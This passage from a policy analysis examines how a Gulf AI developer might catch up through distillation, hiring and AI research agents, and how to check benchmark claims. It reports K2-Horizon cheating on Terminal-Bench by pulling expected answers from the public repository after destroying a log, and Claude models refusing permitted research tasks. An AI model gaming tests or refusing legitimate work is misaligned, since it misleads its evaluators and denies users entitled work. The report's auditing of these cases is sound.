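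OpenAI's figure is smaller still, at 16,000 requests, some of which presumably failed. Guha and colleagues used about twice as many examples, 31,600, in each of their small trials. Training on 16,000 reasoning transcripts would not produce a frontier model, but it might be enough to introduce a way of working that reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to. It helps most in early fine-tuning, when a model picks up basic habits of reasoning and tool use, but most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by someone who works at an American lab that also distils, takes the same position. It says labs use a stronger model's answers mainly to get training started, and prefer them to human experts because they are much cheaper.

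The technology writer Ben Thompson had argued instead that distillation becomes more important as reinforcement learning grows, because a strong closed model can grade the student model's work. In the podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand replied that such grading would be far too expensive and slow. Lambert recalled that one large run at Thinking Machines Lab involved 20 to 40 million attempts. DeepSeek's alleged exchanges would cover less than 1% of those attempts.

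The cost argument is weaker for a state-backed developer. If the grader reads 100,000 tokens per attempt at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, grading 20 to 40 million attempts would cost $10 million to $20 million, which is little to a sovereign fund. Speed and the terms of service would still be problems. Nobody has publicly shown that such a grader would beat a cheaper one trained for the job.

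Public research also gives little reason to think that the strongest closed model would be the best teacher. Guha and colleagues trained better small models with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Lambert said that he and many others had tried and failed to improve on datasets like theirs by using newer, stronger teachers. He was also unsure whether free access to Claude's full reasoning would make an Olmo model smarter.

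People with access to private evidence rate the effect much higher. Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The three agencies called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Public research may well understate what a skilled lab can do with closed models' outputs. Lambert's co-host Florian Brand observed that a lab that published a proper comparison would also have to reveal how it obtained the data.

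But the accusers' private evidence is mostly about requests, so it can establish who asked Claude for what. Measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused labs could do. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day suggests that its staff found the data useful, but doesn't show how much the data improved MiniMax's model. An article in Just Security that argues for penalizing China concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the gain.

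Officials have also been inconsistent. In April, Kratsios had written that foreign copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

Benchmarks can't settle the question. SCSP used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests, to track the gap between the best American and Chinese models. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then widened again to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or around the time the agencies say the extraction began. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers made real progress and that "convergence does not establish causation."

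If closed American models stopped being available as teachers, the effect would vary from lab to lab. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for large technology companies with plenty of data of their own. (Interconnected is a different newsletter from Lambert's Interconnects.)

A developer that starts further behind probably gains more from a good teacher. Fine-tuning on stronger models' output made K2-Horizon's flagship a much better agent. Moonshot, which already had a strong agent and good reinforcement learning, would have had less to learn from Claude. Lambert similarly allows that a lab could gain a few months in a subject where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, by using their answers to get started.

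For a Gulf developer, the value of a closed teacher depends on how much better it is than the best open one. IFM got its result from open teachers alone. Unless Claude or GPT can do something useful that Kimi K3 can't, a closed teacher may add little. Interconnects points out that a company that can't buy enough chips can get extra compute by using an outside model's answers. This gives Chinese labs a motive that Gulf developers lack, because a developer with thousands of idle chips can run an open teacher itself.

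### Theft or reverse engineering

Some people regard distillation as ordinary reverse engineering. In their view, a customer who studies a model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones is doing much the same thing as a carmaker that buys a rival's car and takes it apart. American trade-secret law explicitly excludes reverse engineering from the improper ways to learn a secret.

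Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, takes a version of this position. Asked what Washington should do about distillation, he said, "I would do nothing." Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) relays his interviews with CNBC and TechCrunch, in which he argued that AI companies overreach when they dictate what customers do with the answers they buy. He also noted that these companies had trained on other people's writing without asking, and he wanted smaller American labs to be free to distil openly as paying customers.

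The comparison with a car works for openly bought answers, but not for answers obtained under a false identity, because the same trade-secret law lists misrepresentation among the improper means. Nor does it cover hidden reasoning, which the company deliberately keeps from customers. A seller can also forbid reverse engineering by contract, as the AI companies do, so a Gulf customer that ignored the ban might have a respectable defence against a charge of theft and still lose a claim for breach of contract.

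### Indirect distillation

A developer's model can pick up habits from Claude even if the developer has never used Claude. For example, if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, and Claude tends to rerun a program's tests before declaring a repair finished, K3 could have learned to do the same. K2-Horizon could then have learned the habit from K3's agent sessions.

American companies may be in the same position. Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5 to generate post-training data for its open-weight model Inkling, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026). Cursor's Composer 2 has a more direct connection. The company has acknowledged that the model started from K2.5's weights (Fortune, 2026), so Composer 2 inherited any effect that Claude had on them.

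The evidence for this chain gets weaker towards its beginning:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| IFM trained K2-Horizon on K3's outputs | IFM documented it |
| Moonshot collected millions of Claude's answers | Anthropic alleges it |
| Moonshot trained K3 on those answers | Inferred |
| The answers gave K3 abilities it would otherwise have lacked | Inferred |
| Those abilities reached K2-Horizon | Inferred |

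The fourth step is the hardest to establish because K3 also went through reinforcement learning, which might have taught it to rerun tests without Claude. In that case, K2-Horizon would also rerun tests even if Moonshot had never sent Claude a request.

When a model introduces itself as Claude, that is weak evidence of a connection. IFM saw this in many of its teachers, and Lambert attributes it to fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning. But after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, some users asked it in Chinese what model it was, and it sometimes answered that it was Alibaba's Qwen. In *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, Gjorgjievski (2026) thought distillation was unlikely and that a mixture of stray training text, sensitivity to the wording of the question and perhaps misrouted requests was more plausible. The same causes could make a Chinese model call itself Claude.

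Critics sometimes call open-weight models "distillation washing", meaning that they turn forbidden outputs into permitted ones. A developer that trains on K3 has agreed to Moonshot's licence and has no contract with Anthropic, so Anthropic's terms don't bind it. Lambert offers a more innocent explanation, that open teachers may be popular simply because they are easier to modify and learn from. Avoiding Claude doesn't remove the political risk, however. If the US government sanctioned K3 as stolen technology, models trained on K3's outputs could come under suspicion too. IFM can at least say which teacher wrote each part of its training data. A developer without such records could not show which of its models were unaffected.

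This process may transfer a teacher's skills without its safeguards, which is more a safety issue than an ownership issue.

### What AI companies can do, and what it costs

Anthropic has built systems to look for signs of distillation in customers' requests, and it shares what it finds with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. But legitimate customers' requests can look similar. For example, a developer comparing its own model with Claude might send tens of thousands of near-identical test questions, and it could lose its account if it has not told Anthropic what it is doing.

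Anthropic strengthened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters most often exploited those routes. As a result, the people who most need easy access face the strictest checks. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, described a general trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use.

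Hiding the reasoning is probably more effective. According to Lambert, a model's outputs are much harder to train on without it. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning but quickly began hiding it, which Interconnects attributes to fear of distillation. Early research on reasoning models had relied on Gemini's transcripts, so academics lost a source of data. Customers also lost the chance to see where an answer went wrong. OpenAI tightened its protections again after the campaign it disclosed in September.

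Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because a clear and complete explanation helps a student model for the same reasons it helps a person.

A company could go further and stop selling direct access to its best models, offering them only inside its own products. Lambert doubts any leading lab will do this soon, since so much of the market depends on that access. He also expects distillation to be far harder to restrict than chips, which are physical goods.

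### What Washington has done

The US government moved from warnings to threats during 2026. Kratsios' memo of 23 April accused China of industrial-scale campaigns. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a warning to other countries (TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, as Quartz (2026) reported.

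Kratsios called distillation "vital" for making smaller, more efficient models and condemned only "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". Lambert (2026), in *The Distillation Panic*, feared that this distinction would get lost. He argued that the phrase "distillation attacks" lumps a routine training method together with fraud, and that the bills and executive action it has prompted could hurt American companies that build on Chinese models.

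A ban on those models could also weaken companies' defences. Brand described how Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, tried to analyse an AI agent's attack on its systems. Safeguards on GPT and Claude blocked the work as dangerous, so the company used GLM, a less capable Chinese model.

Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. Anthropic argues that chip controls still help, since a lab needs chips to train on the answers it collects. But those controls do little to restrain a Chinese lab that gets chips elsewhere.

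### When access ends

Customers who follow the rules can still lose access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and other countries of concern might deploy them. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (AsiaOne). It restored them on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare.

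Nineteen days is a long interruption for a developer that depends on a closed model. Its engineers could have switched to another coding assistant with some loss of speed. Replacing a grader in the middle of reinforcement learning is harder, because the new grader scores the same work differently, which changes what the student model learns. A developer whose grader was an open-weight model on its own servers would not have had to stop.

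## Hiring foreign teams and using AI agents as researchers

A developer can download a teacher model, but it still needs people who can choose a data mix and work out why a training run failed. A state-backed developer can hire such people one at a time, open a laboratory where they already live, contract or buy a whole team, or work with a hardware supplier. It can also use AI agents for some of the research.

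### What stays when the people leave

| Arrangement | Main attraction | What the developer keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting individuals | They can start training others at once | Their code and notes, and whatever colleagues learned from them |
| A laboratory abroad | It reaches people who won't move to the Gulf | A working team, if only a few leave; little, if a neighbouring company hires the group |
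| A contracted or purchased team | Its members already know how to work together | The model and any code the contract covers; the skills only if the developer's own staff did the work too |
| Joint work with a supplier | The supplier's engineers know the hardware and how to scale up on it | Training software and tuning rules, though some may suit only that supplier's chips |

Knowledge of which ideas failed is the hardest to keep, because people rarely write it down. A developer can reduce the loss by recording every failed trial and assigning two people to each important job. Both measures slow the work at first, so it can be awkward to ask them of expensive researchers hired to speed it up.

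Hiring researchers can be very expensive. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times later reported that a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, had accepted about $250 million from Meta over four years. Pre-training K2-Horizon's flagship took roughly 62,000 H200 chip-days, which would cost about $3.7 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. Deitke's package would pay for about 67 such runs. Most researchers earn far less, but the comparison explains why a company with a huge cluster might pay so much for someone who could stop it from wasting a few runs.

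Hiring a whole team is expensive too. In March 2024, Microsoft agreed to pay the start-up Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to its models, and hired most of its roughly 70 employees. That is around $9 million per employee. A Gulf buyer would find such a deal harder because the US government reviews foreign investments in sensitive technology companies. Its review of G42's minority stake in the chip company Cerebras delayed Cerebras's stock-market listing until 2025.

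Many people with AI skills move to the UAE. Stanford's AI Index estimated from LinkedIn profiles that the country had a net inflow of about four AI-skilled people per 10,000 members in 2024, the third-highest rate in the world after Luxembourg and Cyprus. The Emirati government counted 120,000 people working in AI and related fields in 2023, four times as many as two years earlier. These figures include people who build chatbots for banks or list machine learning on a profile, so they are of little use for estimating how many people could lead a large training run.

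### The first Falcon team

Abu Dhabi's TII built its first Falcon models with a contractor, LightOn, a Paris company that began by designing optical computing hardware. LightOn had already helped TII with an Arabic model called Noor. In 2023 the two organisations published a paper on RefinedWeb, the filtered web text used to train Falcon. Five of its nine authors were from LightOn.

Three of those five, Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, founded Adaptive ML the same year. The company helps businesses tune open models with reinforcement learning and raised $20 million in March 2024. Another, Guilherme Penedo, joined Hugging Face and led work on FineWeb, a much larger public collection of filtered web text. TII and all its competitors could then download an improved version of something TII had paid to develop.

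TII carried on without them. Two of its own employees on the RefinedWeb paper, Quentin Malartic and Ruxandra Cojocaru, also worked on Falcon 2, so some of the skill had stayed in Abu Dhabi. The usual formula gives a rough idea of what TII attempted next:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
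| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11 billion | over 5 trillion | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 3 (7B) | December 2024 | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-H1 (34B) | May 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

TII's largest runs shrank to about a tenth of their former size and took some twenty months to return to it. The departures may have caused this, but TII may also have wanted smaller models, which are cheaper to run and were improving quickly across the field. In 2025 TII was training with about as much compute as in 2023, while the leading labs were doing far larger runs than before.

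Falcon-180B also shows how few people a large pre-training run can need. Training it took nearly twice as much compute as K2-Horizon's flagship, and the paper on the Falcon series has fewer than twenty authors. But the work on the first Falcon models was mainly filtering web text and training them to predict the next token, with nothing like K2-Horizon's synthetic data, simulated coding projects or reinforcement learning.

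### IFM's 94 contributors

IFM opened laboratories abroad. It was founded in May 2025 and works in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to an article on *K2-Horizon* by the German site KIberblick. IFM released the weights of the K2-Horizon models on 3 September 2026, sixteen months after its founding, and the full technical report in November. But the team had a head start, because MBZUAI had started IFM's open-source project LLM360 in 2023 with Cerebras and Petuum, a company Eric Xing had founded in the United States.

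*K2-Horizon* lists 94 contributors, 77 of them in the core group. Some are probably students or part-time collaborators, so the full-time team was smaller. For comparison, Cursor named 54 contributors for Composer 2, and Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 named more than 500. Of IFM's core group, 35 people worked on training data and 13 on the software and methods for pre-training. A developer that plans its hiring around people who can run a big cluster may therefore underestimate how many people it needs to work on data.

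The list doesn't give employers, but earlier publications show where some of the leaders came from. Xing was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Zhengzhong Liu, who led the project with him, took a doctorate there and then worked at Petuum, a start-up. Mikhail Yurochkin, who led the data work, came from IBM's joint laboratory with MIT, and Xuezhe Ma, one of two leads for pre-training, taught at the University of Southern California. All four were experienced researchers, but IFM did not need a well-known hire from OpenAI or Google to lead the project. Guokan Shang and Hadi Abdine, who had published Arabic-dialect models from MBZUAI's Paris group, helped with mid-training data.

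Joel Hestness and Daria Soboleva, both listed under pre-training, are known for their work at Cerebras. They probably contributed as partners rather than as IFM employees. Cerebras trained the first Jais model with Inception and MBZUAI in 2023, and it had good reason to lend researchers to a customer because G42 accounted for 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024.

IFM trained K2-Horizon on Nvidia chips but still benefited from scaling collapse, a method that Hestness and other Cerebras researchers had developed. If a developer adjusts the training settings correctly for each model's size, the models' loss curves nearly coincide once rescaled. The curves of four K2-Horizon models, with between 3.8 and 36 billion parameters, did so over 22 trillion tokens. An engineer who knows the shared curve can spot a run that departs from it, even without having watched dozens of earlier runs.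 The method turned part of a senior researcher's judgement into a published procedure that anyone could use on any chip.

### Home-grown researchers at DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best test of whether a lab needs senior people from abroad. In a 2025 study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of the people behind five DeepSeek papers. Of the about 200 people they could trace, more than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, many for just a year, and most of that quarter had returned to China.

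So a lab can reach the frontier, or very near it, with mostly local researchers. But DeepSeek's success doesn't show that a Gulf developer could do the same by hiring its own graduates. DeepSeek had a large pool to hire from, since the think tank MacroPolo found that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China. The UAE has around a million citizens, and MBZUAI admitted its first students only in 2021. DeepSeek also grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose engineers had been running large clusters for years.

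The study also measured where people had worked rather than what they knew. Someone who has spent three years training models in Hangzhou has the relevant experience without having held a foreign job. The more useful lesson for a Gulf developer is probably that strong young researchers can learn the work quickly if they have a cluster to practise on and a few capable leaders. IFM's record suggests the same. A team the size of IFM's with all 35,000 chips from one of the November 2025 approvals would have about 370 per person, far more than most academics will ever use.

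### Chinese ties, visas and contracts

Chinese researchers are the largest pool of suitable hires and the most politically sensitive. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that some staff at KAUST, a Saudi university, feared its work with Chinese researchers on an Arabic model could jeopardize its access to American chips. Even when hiring a Chinese researcher is legal, officials who approve chip exports may ask who will use the chips. A careful developer would keep records of which staff can use its clusters and separate hiring individuals from formal partnerships with Chinese labs.

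American immigration policy partly helps Gulf employers. Since September 2025, a US company has had to pay $100,000 for most new H-1B visas for skilled workers living abroad. The UAE offers researchers ten-year residence, and Saudi Arabia also has long-term permits. A researcher who can't get into the United States may find Abu Dhabi attractive, but the fee also makes it harder for IFM to bring people to its Silicon Valley site. Iran's strikes on the Gulf in March 2026 may have made some candidates hesitate.

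Non-compete clauses restrict hiring more in some places than in others. California does not enforce them, so laboratories there can easily hire from one another. Chinese law allows them for up to two years. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining rivals for as long as a year, on full pay. A researcher's inside knowledge may be out of date by then because the field moves so fast. Trade-secret law applies in all three places, and a list of experiments that failed at a previous employer can count as a secret. A developer can draw on new hires' judgement but should not ask them for such a list.

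Keeping people may be harder than hiring them. SignalFire, an investment firm, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic retained 80% of its recent hires for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 64% at Meta, despite Meta's very high pay. Researchers evidently care about things besides money, such as talented colleagues and early use of the best models. A fast follower can't offer that early access, but it can offer a lot of compute and the freedom to publish.

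### Testing the research judgement of AI models

Coding agents can already do much of the routine work. In IFM's chat safety tests, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded nearly 150,000 answers from nine models. A person spending a minute on each would need well over a year of full-time work. In IFM's agent tests, people still judged the hardest cases, in which a user works towards a harmful goal over several turns. But a developer with few senior researchers is short of people who know which experiment to run next.

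*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability separately from programming. The AI model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included choosing pre-training data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt could use a single H100 chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and gave them the same budget and coding model. The best human attempt at each task became the standard of comparison.

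The main measure is how much chip time each needs for the same result:

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours ÷ model's chip-hours

If the expert reaches a score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. The last column of the table compares the final results regardless of speed, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the best expert's.

| Experiments chosen by | Weights | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result |
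|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | closed | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best human expert | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.3 | open | 0.59 (0.33–1.49) | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 0.45 (0.31–0.71) | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 0.09 (0.04–0.19) | 0.23 |

Opus 5.5 beat the best experts at about a thirtieth of the cost ($282 per attempt against $9,123). The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

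The tasks resemble decisions that a Gulf developer has to make. In one example task, which Jaffe and Sherburn published but did not use in the test, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages, including Arabic, and has to choose the 500 million that will train the best small model.

None of 540 final solutions from the models contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the experts' solutions. Most of the models' better solutions combined published methods. The models' lack of novelty is a serious limitation for a lab trying to discover the next method, but a fast follower mainly needs to choose and combine published methods.

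The models were worse than the best people at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. IFM's batch-size decision depended on differences of about 1%, so an agent that rarely repeated experiments might have been confident in a result that was only noise, and an inexperienced team might not have noticed the mistake.

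Real research is also less structured than the test. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The tasks also came with the problem already chosen. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied that choice in *TASTE* by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves.

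### What agents have done for Anthropic

To study the effect of agents inside a leading lab, staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores on well-specified tasks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

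The 80% is a judgement, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it has learned things about working with agents that its competitors have not, and a developer that buys the same agents does not get that knowledge with them.

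METR also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon. Anthropic's experience therefore shows what agents do for a lab that already has hundreds of skilled people. Whether agents help a lab without such people catch up depends on whether they can do researchers' work themselves or only make existing researchers more productive.

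If one lab has 300 researchers and another has 30, and agents double everyone's output, the first lab still does ten times as much research as the second. But if agents can work alone, and each lab can run enough of them to match 300 researchers, the totals are 600 and 330, and the larger lab's advantage falls to less than two to one. METR's findings fit the first case better for now. TasteVal suggests that the second is getting closer, at least for small experiments with a clear score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

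### The leaders have the best agents

Leading labs can use their strongest models before anyone else. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5's multiplier was about four times GLM 5.3's and five times Kimi K3's. If the multiplier doubles every three months, those ratios correspond to a lag of six or seven months. The closed Opus 4.8 wrote all the code for the open models, so a developer that also used open models for coding might do worse.

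Paying for a closed agent doesn't fully solve this. Under the ban on building competing models, a Gulf developer would need permission before using Claude as its research staff. The models may also refuse the work. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both declined one of the eight TasteVal tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn left out Fable 5.0 because it refused so many.

The objection is strong if the aim is to overtake the leaders. If an agent makes Anthropic's experienced staff twice as fast and a weaker agent gives a less experienced team a somewhat smaller boost, that team falls further behind. But a follower can gain a lot from an agent that isn't the best. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 reached 89% of the best experts' final result, and a developer that can't hire such experts should compare the agents with the staff it has. Open agents also improve quickly. Kimi K3's multiplier was five times Kimi K2.5's.

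TasteVal measured experiments run one after another on a single chip, and even with a bigger cluster, a researcher has to wait for each result before learning from it. Spare chips can still help by running many lines of research in parallel and letting the agent think for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty range included no gain. Nobody has reported the same test on an open model, but a Gulf developer could easily run it.

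A developer with few senior researchers could also use IFM's published checkpoints to test, at little expense, how far to trust an agent. It could give the agent the K2-Horizon checkpoint that kept looking for /workspace, along with that checkpoint's poor scores, but withhold internet access and the published explanation. If the agent asks for more programming data, it still needs a person to supervise it.

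## Judging how near the frontier the result is

Developers usually announce a new model with a table showing that it matches or beats famous rivals. The table can mislead even if every number is accurate, because the developer chose the tests, the rivals and the settings. A government that paid for the model needs its own way to check how it compares.

### Checking a claim

Five checks catch most of the problems:

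1. Find out who ran the tests. The best evidence comes from an independent tester that ran every model the same way. Scores copied from rivals' own announcements are the weakest, because companies use different settings.
2. Search the training data for the test questions, including reworded copies. If the developer hasn't published the data, look for scores on tests written after training ended.
3. Compare each rival's score in the table with the score its own maker reports. A large shortfall suggests an old version or a low setting.
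4. Count the attempts and the models behind each answer, and ask for the score with one attempt and no help.
5. List the strongest models available on the launch date and see which ones are missing.

### K2 Think

MBZUAI (2025) claimed at launch that K2 Think "outperforms flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger". The claim was based on the average score over four mathematics tests, which was 67.99 for K2 Think, 67.20 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and 64.43 for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3.1. K2 Think scored below both models on LiveCodeBench and the science test GPQA-Diamond, according to the developers' own table.

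Later in September 2025, the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, which runs the MathArena mathematics tests, published a critique called *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. Its most serious finding was that K2 Think's training data contained at least 87 of the 173 problems in Omni-MATH-HARD, one of the four mathematics tests, and about 22% of the LiveCodeBench problems. This overlap doesn't show how much the model gained from it, but the lead over GPT-OSS 120B was so small that an advantage of 2.4 percentage points on those 87 problems would explain all of it.

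The lab also objected that K2 Think was given three attempts at each question, with an outside model to plan and another to choose the answer, while every other model was given one attempt and no outside model. Cheng and colleagues published scores for K2 Think alone, but not in the main comparison. Averaged the same way, those scores come to 63.6, below the average for Nemotron 32B, a model of the same size that Nvidia had released in July.

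According to the lab, the developers ran a rival model, GPT-OSS, at medium reasoning effort instead of high. OpenAI's model card gives GPT-OSS 120B 80.0% on AIME 2025 at medium effort and 92.5% at high, and Cheng and colleagues measured 84.59%. Replacing the 84.59% with OpenAI's high-effort figure would alone put GPT-OSS 120B ahead on the overall average. The lab also found that the Qwen3 scores seemed to come from versions that Alibaba had already replaced.

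The last objection concerned the average itself, which counts every question equally. Omni-MATH-HARD has 173 of the 263 questions, so the test with the contaminated data supplied two thirds of the result. Recalculating from the developers' own scores shows how much this matters:

| Average | K2 Think with help | K2 Think alone | Nemotron 32B | GPT-OSS 120B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
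| Every question equal (as published) | 68.0 | 63.6 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| Every test equal | 76.6 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| Without Omni-MATH-HARD | 81.9 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

K2 Think beats the two larger models only in the first row, and only with help.

When the SRI Lab ran K2 Think on MathArena, it found that the model was competent but did not match GPT-OSS 120B or DeepSeek V3.1, and did not even beat GPT-OSS 20B. The K2 Think paper also misreports GPT-OSS 20B's score on LiveCodeBench. The text lists it as 42.20 and describes K2 Think as much better, but the table lists it as 73.22, well above K2 Think's 63.97. The 42.20 belongs to a Qwen model in the next row.

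The developers answered the contamination charge only indirectly. When they released K2 Think V2 in January 2026, they said its data pipeline had been cleared of benchmark questions, according to Pulse 2.0's *MBZUAI, G42, And Cerebras Release K2 Think V2, An Open Reasoning System*. On the original model's download page, Cheng and colleagues still label the best-of-three scores "pass@1", which normally means a single attempt.

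The critique is correct, and readers can confirm most of it from the developers' own paper. K2 Think was a good mathematics model for its size, roughly comparable to Nemotron 32B, but it did not match models twenty times larger.

### K2-Horizon

The results for IFM's next big release are easier to trust. Artificial Analysis has scored the flagship model independently, and IFM published its pre-training data and the programs that generated the rest of its training data. Anyone can therefore search the data for test questions, although they must regenerate the fine-tuning data first.

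*K2-Horizon* compares the flagship with four open-weight and three closed models. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Test | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 (open) | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon-Verified (long tasks with software tools) | 65.3 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
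| CritPt (research-level physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 22.9 | 16.9 |

K2-Horizon's best result is on Toolathlon-Verified, where it beat all four open-weight rivals and finished just ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra. But the test has only 108 tasks, so the lead over Terra is about half a task. IFM also ran Terra at high effort, not at the maximum effort it used for Sonnet 5. The lead over GLM-5.2 is more meaningful, at about six tasks.

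K2-Horizon is weak on Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, as IFM acknowledges. Its CritPt score was less than half of GLM-5.2's. This pattern is expected, because IFM concentrated its reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on agent tasks.

IFM also audited its own successes, which few developers do. K2-Horizon passed 500 of 712 attempts at Terminal-Bench. A judge model reviewed all 500 and flagged 24 as cheating, which lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. In one case, the agent accidentally destroyed the database log it was supposed to recover, found the benchmark's public repository on GitHub, and wrote "Jackpot!" when it saw the expected data. IFM did not audit rival models, so the fair comparison is still between the unaudited scores.

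The choice of comparison models does the most to make the model look strong. IFM calls the three closed models "closed frontier models", but the table leaves out Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, both stronger than Sonnet 5. It also leaves out Kimi K3, even though IFM had used K3 as a teacher.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines tests of agent work, coding, science and general knowledge into one number. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) relays posts in which Artificial Analysis scored K2-Horizon at 47 and, a day earlier, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 62, behind only Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. K2-Horizon was therefore at least 15 points behind the two leaders in September 2026.

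The same post reported that K2-Horizon scored 30 points higher than its predecessor, which implies that the earlier model would score about 17. Its distance from the leaders was hard to see at IFM's previous launch, because the chart in MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) compared that model with small and medium-sized open models.

### Points, months and long tasks

Index scores measure distance from the frontier in points, but the amount of progress a point represents varies. A fifteen-point gap could represent a year of progress or one unusually good release.

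Measuring in months is easier to understand:

lag = date the follower reached a score − date a leader first reached it

The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on which scores are counted. *How far behind are open models?* calculates the lag separately for each test. At each step in the score, usually every 5%, it finds how much earlier a closed model first passed that step than an open model did. The lag can't be measured at steps that no open model has reached, so the average leaves out the levels where open models are struggling.

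The third measure is the length or difficulty of the tasks a model can finish without help. It matters because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Two models that get each step right 99% and 98% of the time look almost identical on single questions, but on a hundred-step task where any mistake means failure, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%.

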